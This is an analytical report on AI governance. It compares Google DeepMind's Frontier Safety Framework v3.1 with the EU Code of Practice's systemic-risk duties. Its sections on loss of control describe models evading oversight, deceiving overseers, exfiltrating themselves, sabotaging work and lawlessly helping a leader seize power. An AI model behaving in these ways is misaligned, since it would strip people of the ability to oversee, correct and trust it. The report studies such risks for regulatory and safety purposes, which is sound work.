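# Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and the Systemic Risk Duties of the EU Code of Practice

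## The two documents and what a comparison of them can show

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's policy on the most dangerous things its AI models might become able to do. It explains how the company tests for such abilities, which protections it adds when it finds them, and how it decides whether to release the model. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first version in May 2024. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers much of the same ground. Independent experts wrote it to give companies a practical way to follow the European Union's AI Act, and Google signed it in July 2025. Google has therefore made two sets of commitments about the same models. It can rewrite the Framework at will, but the Code is backed by the AI Act.

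### Google's framework

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, came out on 17 April 2026. It covers only harms that could follow from a model's strongest capabilities, and the company's general AI Principles cover the rest. Three of its four risk domains concern misuse by people: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a highly persuasive model in ways that could cause large-scale harm. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D) with misalignment, where a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. A model that speeds up AI research could weaken society's ability to manage AI risks, and a misaligned model could get around human oversight. Before version 3.1, misalignment was a separate domain, which Google labelled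 exploratory.

Most of the framework depends on thresholds called critical capability levels, or CCLs. A CCL is a level of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to follow them. Because a CCL describes what a model could do with its safeguards off, Google may still release a model that is above a CCL if it judges that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

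Version 3.1 added a lower level, the tracked capability level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. Google applies its mitigation and acceptance process to TCLs "proportionately". Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, raises this as a weakness of the CBRN levels in particular, because their CCL and TCL differ in little else.

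CCLs and TCLs mark how dangerous a model is, whereas an alert threshold marks the point at which a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. Google sets it slightly below the CCL. Suppose Google tests a model in spring and plans the next full assessment for autumn. If the spring scores on biological tasks cross the alert threshold, an improved version could pass the CCL over the summer, before that assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google must work out how close it is to the CCL and prepare a response plan. The plan will usually consist of mitigations, but if the risk is still acceptable and the CCL still distant, Google may move the alert threshold instead. TCLs have no alert thresholds.

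Google has defined five CCLs and two TCLs. "Uplift" in the definitions means help beyond what a person could get without generative AI.

| Domain | Level | Definition in brief |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CBRN uplift TCL | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| CBRN | CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Gives the same actors uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale |
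| Cyber | Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understands its own deployment, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |
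| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

The framework covers risk domains unevenly. It has no TCL for cyber or manipulation, so it has no level for significant but not severe harm in those domains. Misalignment has a TCL, but both of its CCLs measure skill at AI research. A model that was very good at hiding from its overseers but mediocre at research would therefore reach the TCL but neither CCL.

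Google runs a five-step process over these levels at various points in a model's development and again after release. In the first step, risk identification, Google reviews a wide range of possible harms and picks out those that could be significant or severe, using its internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research. This step produced the current four domains, and Google has written specific harm scenarios for each.

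The next step is inherent risk assessment, which covers how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Google carries out a critical capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. This assessment centres on early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities using the scenarios from the first step. Later versions of the same model get a lighter check, usually after a round of post-training, in which developers refine the model's behaviour after its main training. A later version goes through the full assessment again only if it has become materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

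The third step is mitigation. Security mitigations keep people from stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Deployment mitigations counter harm once the model is in use, for example by training it to refuse certain requests and monitoring how people use it. Google then assesses the risk that remains with these protections in place. For a model at a CCL, it must also write a safety case, a documented argument that it has reduced the severe risks tied to that CCL to an acceptable level.

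The final step is the risk acceptance determination. A model that reaches no CCL or TCL passes immediately because it is judged to lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harm scenarios. If a model has reached one, an internal governance body must decide whether the residual risk is acceptable before general release.

The second step is therefore very important. Google applies some protections to all its models, but the framework requires neither a residual risk assessment nor a safety case for a model that tests below every level. If a threshold were badly placed, or a test underrated the model, the error would go uncorrected before release.

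### Article 55 and the ten commitments

The AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Article 55(1) gives companies that provide models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate each model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could create in the EU, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

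The article gives little detail on how to do any of this, and the Code exists to supply it. Thirteen experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, and "the Code" below means that chapter. It consists of ten commitments, all citing Article 55(1) as a legal basis and nearly all divided into several numbered measures. Signatories commit to the following:

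1. Adopt a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, follow it, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.
2. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model through a structured process, always including four specified ones (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), and write scenarios for each.
3. Analyse each risk by gathering information, testing the model, modelling the risk, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release.
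4. Set criteria for what counts as an acceptable risk, and go ahead with the model only if it meets them.
5. Put in place safety mitigations that hold up against people trying to defeat them.
6. Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, to a standard that names the attackers it must withstand.
7. Send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and mitigations before placing the model on the market.
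8. Assign clear responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, fund that work and promote a healthy risk culture.
9. Track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.
10. Keep records of all this, and publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports where systemic risk makes that necessary.

Commitments 2 to 6 form a loop that closely resembles Google's five steps. A signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. Google decides whether the risks are acceptable once, at the end, after mitigation. The difference in order probably matters little, since both schemes require someone to find the remaining risk acceptable before the model is released.

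The two texts even share phrasing. In a residual risk assessment, Google may consider the chance of its mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and Measure 4.1 of the Code, on safety margins, uses the same three words in the same order. Google's framework mentions neither the Code nor the AI Act, but its drafters very probably consulted the Code.

### What signing means

Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Signing gives a company a simpler relationship with its regulator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, for signatories that adhere to the Code, enforcement will focus on monitoring that adherence. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company can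 also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the simpler way to show compliance with the duties in the chapters it skips. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, while the Commission lists Google as a signatory to the whole Code.

In the same FAQ, written in the summer of 2025, the Commission says that if a signatory has not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and help it carry out the rest. The Commission set no end date for this approach.

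Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the law. The binding duty is in Article 55 of the Act, and the Code's first stated objective says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting describe their chapter as a way of complying with the systemic-risk obligations, which leaves room for other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool, but this does not settle whether Google handled a given model properly. The AI Office could in principle find that a company had breached Article 55 even if it had followed every measure in the Code.

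Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry more legal weight than the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. The Code gives no such presumption. However, a signatory that misses one of the Code's measures may still have satisfied Article 55 by other means.

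These distinctions have had financial consequences since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

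### What an outsider can and cannot see

The AI Office sees more of a signatory's documentation than the public does. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory gives the AI Office unredacted access to its Safety and Security Framework within five business days of confirming it. Under Measure 10.2, it has to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The same difference in access applies to Model Reports. Signatories also keep more detailed records, which they hand over only when the AI Office asks.

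So an omission from the public text does not prove a breach. For example, Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's Framework to estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. Google's published framework has no such estimate. People outside Google and the AI Office can't tell whether Google never made one, or gave one to the AI Office but left it out of the public version to protect commercially sensitive information.

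Some gaps in Google's public text matter more than others. Measure 1.1 also requires the Framework to contain a high-level description of the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets this as a description of how the signatory will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. On that reading, risk identification and safeguards are central to a framework, and even a summary ought to mention them. Model Reports and incident reports go to the regulator, so a published policy could reasonably omit much of the detail about them. A direct conflict, where Google's public text permitted something that a measure forbids, would be more significant than any gap. Redaction could not explain it, because leaving material out of a summary does not make the summary contradict the full document.

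Google's competitors have made this kind of checking easier. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) "and other regulatory requirements", and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The announcement did not name the EU Code or list manipulation among the risks. By July 2026 Anthropic was describing the framework as also covering harmful manipulation, which brings it into line with the four risks specified in the Code. OpenAI (2026) addressed the Code more explicitly in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, which explains how the company's practices align with the Code and with the Californian law. OpenAI also has an internal risk policy that goes further than the law requires.

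Google appears to have published nothing comparable. The GovAI reviewer noted this and tentatively welcomed it, on the view that the other two companies had no need to split their policies. That view has some merit, since a company with one framework cannot hold its public and legal promises to different standards. But the absence leaves outsiders unsure whether version 3.1 is the Safety and Security Framework that Google gave the AI Office or whether Google gave it a longer one. The reviewer also noticed that version 3.1 refers throughout to "Google", where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". Because Google is the signatory of the Code, the change is weak evidence that version 3.1 is also meant to meet Google's legal duties.

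Version 3.1 also seems to be the latest. It is the last of the four editions listed on Google DeepMind's site, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found it still the newest on 23 September. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against CCLs and also against TCLs, which first appeared in version 3.1. Neither a later edition nor a Google document written for the EU appears to have come out since.

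Earlier outside comparisons used older material. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the industry's practices to the Code's measures in the month the Code appeared. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared company frameworks with the measures, using version 3.0 of Google's framework. Both came before TCLs and before the AI Office had enforcement powers.

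An outsider can use this kind of evidence to give one of three verdicts on each duty in the Code. A duty is *met in the text* when Google commits to it in binding language in the published framework. For example, Google's statement that it conducts a critical capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model counts as a commitment, but its statement that it "may engage relevant external actors" where appropriate does not. This verdict doesn't establish whether Google keeps the commitment, or whether the AI Office would find the promised measure "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art", terms on which many of the Code's duties depend.

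A duty is *met in practice only* when Google has fulfilled it for a particular model without committing to do so for the next. For example, the Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on independent external safety testing, but the framework contains no firm commitment to such testing, so Google could drop it for its next model without breaking a published commitment.

The remaining duties are *not shown in public*, meaning that no public document establishes that Google meets them. This verdict applies whether Google meets the duty in papers that only the AI Office holds or does not meet it at all.

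## Matching Google's risk domains to the systemic risks in the Code

Commitment 2 requires a signatory to identify the systemic risks a model poses before any testing. If it overlooks a risk at this stage, it will not later write scenarios for that risk, test for it or decide whether it is acceptable. Every signatory must assess four specified risks and search for any others that meet the legal definition of systemic risk. Google's four domains match the specified risks fairly well, but its published text contains much less evidence of a search for others.

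### How a signatory identifies systemic risks

Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* first requires the signatory to list risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. The list is based on five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, non-human welfare, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The signatory must also consider general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones (including serious incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the AI Office.

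Next, the signatory analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. Three characteristics from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk are essential. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities (those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models), have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread across the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their users. Six further characteristics inform the judgement but do not decide it, such as how fast the harm could arrive, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether a few people could trigger it.

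The sources of a risk include a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its setting allows it to do). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity and the degree of human oversight as an example of an affordance.

The signatory then decides which of the listed risks are systemic and adds the four specified ones regardless of what the analysis found. Under Measure 2.2, it writes scenarios describing how each identified risk might come about. These steps are part of the full assessment a signatory carries out before placing a model on the market, although it may reuse earlier work that still applies.

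### The four specified risks

The Code's CBRN risk covers "attacks or accidents". Google counts CBRN as a misuse risk, and it defines misuse in a footnote as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. If a university laboratory followed a model's flawed advice on handling a pathogen and the pathogen escaped, the case would fit the Code's definition but not Google's, because no threat actor was involved. Google's biological tests would still detect much of the relevant knowledge, since attackers and honest researchers need many of the same facts. Its safeguards may work less well against accidents. For example, user verification, one of the measures Google lists, can keep out an attacker but can't prevent a mistake by a verified biologist.

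Google's CBRN levels also cover a narrower range of actors than the Code, because both concern those with low to medium resources. The Code's definition includes lowering the barriers for such people but also increasing the impact an attacker can achieve, so it would cover a well-funded group that used a model to make its weapon deadlier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is sample text for an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code, suggests an extra tier for models that could raise experts to the level of leading state weapons programmes. A model that strong would probably have reached Google's existing CCL already, so this gap matters less than the one on accidents.

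The Code describes cyber attacks by the nature of the operation ("large-scale sophisticated"), while Google describes them by the damage ("high impact" attacks causing harm "at severe scale"). A crude attack that shut down a region's hospitals would fit Google's wording more easily than the Code's. A skilled campaign that planted back doors in thousands of European company networks would clearly fit the Code's wording, but Google would first have to judge whether the expected harm was severe. If it was not, Google has no cyber TCL that would cover the case. These are edge cases, though. A model that could find vulnerabilities and write exploits on a large scale would be a concern under both definitions, and Google does not restrict its cyber level to particular kinds of attackers.

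Harmful manipulation is the only domain whose level Google still calls exploratory, and Google warns that the level may change substantially. The Code does not treat any specified risk as exploratory. The label seems to have had little effect on the amount of testing. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the CCL assessment for manipulation takes up about eleven pages, more than the CBRN and cyber assessments combined.

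The wording of the level is a bigger problem. Google's level requires a model to change both beliefs and behaviour, whereas the Code's risk covers the distortion of either. If a model convinced millions of people of a falsehood about a vaccine, but most of them got vaccinated anyway, only the Code's definition would clearly apply. Google also counts only changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". The Code gives particular attention to long conversations too, but its definition extends to personalised targeting by any route. If someone has a model write a million tailored emails, the recipients never interact with the model, so on a literal reading Google's level does not cover this. Google also limits the level to "identified high stakes contexts", which its framework does not list, while the Code specifies large populations and high-stakes decision-makers.

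Google's structure differs most from the Code's on loss of control. The Code treats this as a single risk with many possible causes, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Google divides the causes between its Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which covers deception and a model's knowledge of its own situation, and its ML R&D CCLs, which cover AI that improves AI. No level covers self-replication, although Google notes that its security measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself.

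Google expects misalignment to reach a severe scale at the higher capabilities that the ML R&D CCLs describe. This assumes that a model could not cause a severe loss of control without being an excellent AI researcher. METR allows for the possibility that it could, and gives sabotage its own tier, separate from AI research, because the two abilities may differ. But METR also notes that strategic sabotage is thought to need high reliability on long projects, and automating research needs that too. Google's assumption is therefore plausible, but the framework offers no evidence for it. If the assumption is wrong, a model could pose a severe risk of escaping human control without Google having to write a safety case.

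Much therefore depends on the stealth level, whose definition the GovAI reviewer calls notably vague in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer could not tell which evaluations would show that a model had reached this level, and considers it arguably the most important TCL to get right. In practice, Google has gone further than the text of its framework. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a chapter headed "Loss of Control", the Code's term. The chapter covers the TCL, the CCLs and the model's alignment, and includes a holistic assessment of loss of control risks.

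### The search for other risks

Google describes its search for risks in terms close to those of Measure 2.1. It says it identifies risks that "could stem from" its models, analyses their characteristics, and takes into account the models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances". When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) already said that its assessments included "systematic risk identification". However, the Future of Life Institute found no formal method in that version for choosing the domains, only a reference to "early research".

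Version 3.1 describes more fully how Google chooses its risk domains but still bases the choice on early research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also relied on early research and covered the same domains. Google may have searched widely each time and reached the same answer, but outsiders cannot check, because it does not appear to have published the other risks it considered or its reasons for dropping them. In METR's sample text, the developer commits to giving those reasons in its model cards. The Code does not require signatories to publish these reasons, but they must document risk identification in the Model Report, as CSET explains, so the AI Office should be able to see how Google chose.

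Weak commitments on unfamiliar risks are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on categories fixed in advance. The Future of Life Institute was somewhat more favorable to Google, crediting it for stating that it would keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other domains. Google kept that statement in version 3.1 of its framework and extended it to significant risks. This is a real commitment, but Google ties it to its general research rather than to the release of a model. If a new Gemini model were the first that could control robots well, Measure 2.1 would require Google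 to consider the implications before release. In its framework, Google says only that it runs its risk process "as appropriate" on various versions of a model.

Google's sources for identifying risks are another weak point. The examples it gives leave out monitoring after release. Monitoring comes in at the next step, where Google mentions learning from incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". Google does not say how incidents outside those domains would inform risk identification, although Measure 2.1 specifically includes incidents and monitoring among its inputs. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to assess systemic risk using data on how people use released models, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

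### "Significant or severe" and the legal test

Google considers a wide range of risks and keeps those that could be "significant or severe". Before version 3.1, it kept only severe ones. Adding "significant" brought the filter closer to the Act, which refers to a "significant impact on the Union market", but Google's filter and the Act's test still select different things.

The size of the impact is only one part of the legal test. Google's scope statement covers another part by limiting the framework to risks from "high-impact capabilities", a term the Act defines. The Act also requires that the impact can spread across the value chain. Google's framework has no such requirement, so in that respect it is broader than the Act.

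The Act's test of size may cover more harms than Google's, because its definition allows an impact to be significant due to a model's reach. A chatbot that slightly worsened the mental health of tens of millions of people might qualify, even if no single user suffered clinically severe harm. Google could call that harm significant in total, but it would struggle to write a level for it, because its levels mostly describe capabilities. If the chatbot caused the harm by habitually flattering users, the problem would be a propensity, which a weaker model could also have.

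That last point also helps Google, because the Act covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting call this limit the core component of the definition and urge the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to such risks.

On the chairs' reading, CSAM is probably not a systemic risk, despite being a grave harm, because image generators far behind the frontier can already produce it. A signatory must still list it, since Appendix 1.1 names it, but may exclude it after analysis. Much discrimination would be excluded for the same reason. Other threats to fundamental rights might still qualify. A model that could read and cross-reference the private messages of an entire population would threaten privacy in a way that weaker models could not, and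 Appendix 1.3 lists capabilities for "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a source of systemic risk. Public health risks also vary. Google's CBRN domain covers engineered pandemics, while whether the effect of chatbots on mental health qualifies depends on evidence that is still thin.

The Code's recitals give some guidance for doubtful cases, but it can support either including or excluding a risk. Signatories should read Appendix 1 in light of the legal definition of systemic risk, which supports leaving out a risk that is not specific to frontier models. They also accept a precautionary principle, under which they should consider the direction of current trends in adoption and research when data are too poor for a complete assessment. A company would therefore have a weak case for excluding mental health simply because the studies were inconclusive.

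### Whether Google's other policies could count

Google responds to the criticism that its framework is too narrow by saying that it was never meant to cover everything. Google says its other responsibility and safety practices "address other risks", and Google DeepMind writes on its website that it evaluates its systems against "a broad spectrum of risks". A company can have a serious child-safety programme that it doesn't mention in a document about bioweapons and cyber attacks.

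Measure 2.1 does not require a signatory to run its whole search for risks under one policy, so these practices could well be part of that search. The internal taxonomies that Google already consults may include privacy, hate speech and child safety. If Google listed those risks, analysed them and concluded that they were not systemic, it would have complied with the measure, and the Code would require nothing further on them.

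The argument fails for any risk that turns out to be systemic. Google would have to write scenarios for it, analyse it, set acceptance criteria and report on it to the AI Office. A content policy that bans certain outputs does not meet these requirements. Google would also need to describe the process in its Safety and Security Framework, as Measure 1.1 requires. The sentence about complementary practices in version 3.1 states that they exist but does not explain how they meet the Code.

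### Concentration of power, from list to scenario

Concentration of power is a harder case for Google's approach than CSAM because it is plausibly specific to frontier models. The Code does not define the term, but it could reasonably mean that AI lets a small group take or keep control without the cooperation of the many people the group would otherwise have needed.

This risk goes on the list automatically because it is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. A provider would then gather information on, for example, how much of its own staff's work the model can do, how governments and large companies use similar models, and how capable forecasters expect the next generation to be.

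The risk would meet the first essential characteristic of a systemic risk fairly easily, because only a very capable model could replace a ministry's officials or a laboratory's researchers. It could also significantly affect the EU market, by damaging democratic institutions or giving one company control of an industry. It is harder to establish that the risk would spread across the value chain. If the people who control a model use it themselves to gain power, the harm need not pass through any other company. But if the provider sells the model to many governments and firms, the risk would spread with the sales, because several of them could use it in the same way. The contributing characteristics support including the risk, since a few actors could trigger the harm and it could be very hard to reverse.

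The provider would find sources of the risk in all three of the Code's groups. Relevant capabilities include long-horizon planning and automating AI research. Propensities include "lawlessness", which the Code defines as acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a lawless model doing their work would remove that check. Affordances include access to computing power and the provider's release strategy. Restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted users can itself concentrate power. METR notes in its sample text that wide outside use of a model's AI research abilities may reduce this risk.

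The Code tells signatories to interpret it in line with its purpose, so a careful provider would probably conclude that the risk is systemic and then write at least one scenario. For example, a head of government wants to falsify an election result, but senior officials refuse to help, so the leader uses thousands of copies of a model to do their work.

Google's framework has no obvious place for that scenario. The ML R&D CCLs come closest, since Google says they mark capabilities at which "structural risks" may become severe. But Google does not define structural risks, and the scenario involves no AI research. The misuse levels concern CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation. Google considers misuse by insiders in those domains and concludes that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough. Those controls work against a rogue employee but would do little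 about a paying customer with lawful access or the people who run the company. Google may have weighed concentration of power and rejected it, perhaps because of the value-chain requirement, but it has not said so publicly.

### Scenarios for the four domains

Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for the risks a signatory has identified. Google has such scenarios for its four domains but does not publish them in the framework. The CBRN levels refer to "reference scenarios" without describing any, and the Future of Life Institute found no list in version 3.0 either. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed scenario for a biological attack could help an attacker. The justification is weaker for manipulation, where even a short description of the high-stakes contexts would let outsiders judge whether Google's tests fit them. Google discloses more for individual models. The Gemini 4 Argon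 report has threat-model sections for CBRN, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control.

### Verdicts on Commitment 2

| Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Identify CBRN risks | Met in the text for attacks; not shown in public for accidents |
| Identify cyber offence | Met in the text |
| Identify harmful manipulation | Met in the text for manipulation in conversation with a model; not shown in public for other routes |
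| Identify loss of control | Met in the text for significant harm, and for severe harm linked to AI research; met in practice only for the risk as a whole |
| Search for further risks and analyse them | Met in the text as a general process; not shown in public that it covers all five types of risk or repeats for each model |
| Decide which further risks are systemic under the Act | Not shown in public |
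| Write scenarios | Met in the text for Google's four domains; not shown in public for any other risk |

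## Using capability levels and alert thresholds as systemic risk tiers

Once a signatory knows which risks to assess, it has to define in advance the capability levels at which it will treat a model differently. The Code calls these systemic risk tiers. Google's CCLs and TCLs serve the same purpose, because a model that reaches one goes through extra assessment and mitigation. But the Code sets conditions on tiers, and Google's levels meet some better than others.

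### The three conditions

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory must define its tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The definitions may also include other elements, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. A signatory may use other acceptance criteria for any further systemic risk it has identified that does not suit tiers, but not for the four specified risks, so Google needs tiers for CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

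The measure doesn't explain these conditions, but the reasons for them are fairly clear. A company can test capabilities before release, whereas harm appears only afterwards. If the tiers are measurable, the company can't easily change them once it has seen the results. And a tier that the current model hasn't reached commits the company to a response before it is under pressure to release the next model.

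Measure 4.1 also does not specify how exact the measurement must be. Measure 3.4, on estimating risk, allows qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical", so a tier probably does not need a number. A reasonable test is whether two competent teams with the same evidence would usually agree on whether a model had reached the tier. The table applies that test and the other two conditions to each level in version 3.1.

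| Level | Based on capabilities? | Measurable? | Next published level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift TCL | Yes, with an estimate of harm | Partly: no cut-off for "material risk" or "significant" harm | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Yes, with an estimate of harm | Partly: no cut-off for "severe", and the scenarios are secret | None |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Yes, with an estimate of harm | Partly: no cut-off for "sufficient uplift", "high impact" or "severe" | None |
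| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL) | Yes, with an estimate of harm | Partly: no cut-off for "substantially" or "severe", and no list of high-stakes contexts | None |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Yes | Weakly: depends on what Google "cannot rule out" | The ML R&D CCLs, which concern a different ability |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Only indirectly: it describes an effect of using the model | In principle, but Google gives no rate of progress | ML R&D automation level 1 |
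| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Yes | Mostly: it compares the model with a human team and its costs | None |

The last column matters only for a model that has reached the level in that row. A model below a domain's CCL still has a tier it has not reached, so Google meets the condition.

### Measuring "significant" and "severe"

All four misuse levels depend on how large the harm would be, but Google does not quantify "significant" or "severe". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, by contrast, treats a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. METR's sample framework sets its CBRN tier at weapons that could kill more than 100 people. Neither figure would help an attacker, so security is not a good reason to omit such numbers.

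The CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs all refer to additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Because Google doesn't put a number on "severe", it is also unclear whether the word describes the damage from the event or the expected harm. For example, if model A adds a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people and model B adds a 50 percent chance of an attack that kills 40, each adds 20 expected deaths. If "severe" describes the attack and the cut-off is 50 deaths, only model A reaches the CCL. If it describes the expected harm, either both models reach the CCL or neither does.

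The CBRN TCL and CCL differ mainly in the scale of harm and are hard to tell apart by testing. A study of how much a model helps novices would be relevant to both. To decide which level a model had reached, Google would need a separate estimate of how large the resulting attacks could be. The distinction matters because only the CCL calls for a safety case.

Google has made one part of the measurement firmer by assessing uplift at its misuse levels against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. If it compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model appearing to add much. OpenAI does something similar for its middle CBRN tier, using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

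Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among the industry body's member companies, describes clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk as inherently difficult to set. This is a serious argument against fixed numbers, because new software vulnerabilities keep emerging while defenders patch old ones, and a capability that counts as advanced today may soon be ordinary. A tier based on a fixed list of exploits would therefore go out of date. But Google's cyber level has a related problem. Expected harm depends partly on how good the world's defences are, so a model could move above or below the CCL without changing.

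A company can also set numerical thresholds that measure the wrong thing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes two in xAI's framework of August 2025. xAI's models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. The institute found that xAI had not tied these figures to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. The figures are also poor measures of capability, because a refusal rate mostly reflects how well training restrains a model, and dishonesty is a propensity. xAI's thresholds would therefore fail the Code's capability condition, even though they were measurable. Google's misuse levels meet that condition but are hard to measure.

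METR's sample comes closer to meeting both. A model reaches the sample's first cyber tier when it succeeds half the time on offensive security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer times experts on a set of challenges, runs the model on the same set, and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds about half the time. For CBRN, three companies had treated named models as possibly dangerous, so METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks also reaches the tier, unless better evidence shows otherwise.

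METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm, and that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier. Comparing a model with earlier ones also carries over any mistakes the earlier developers made. Still, Google could keep its harm-based definitions and publish the test results it would normally treat as reaching each level. Outsiders could then check whether Google had applied the same standard to successive models.

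Google's vagueness is typical of the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave every company they scored less than 25 percent for defining its risk tolerances, often because words such as "severe" had no measurable conditions attached. Following industry practice is a weak defence under the Code, though. It affects the many duties that depend on the state of the art, but Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be measurable regardless.

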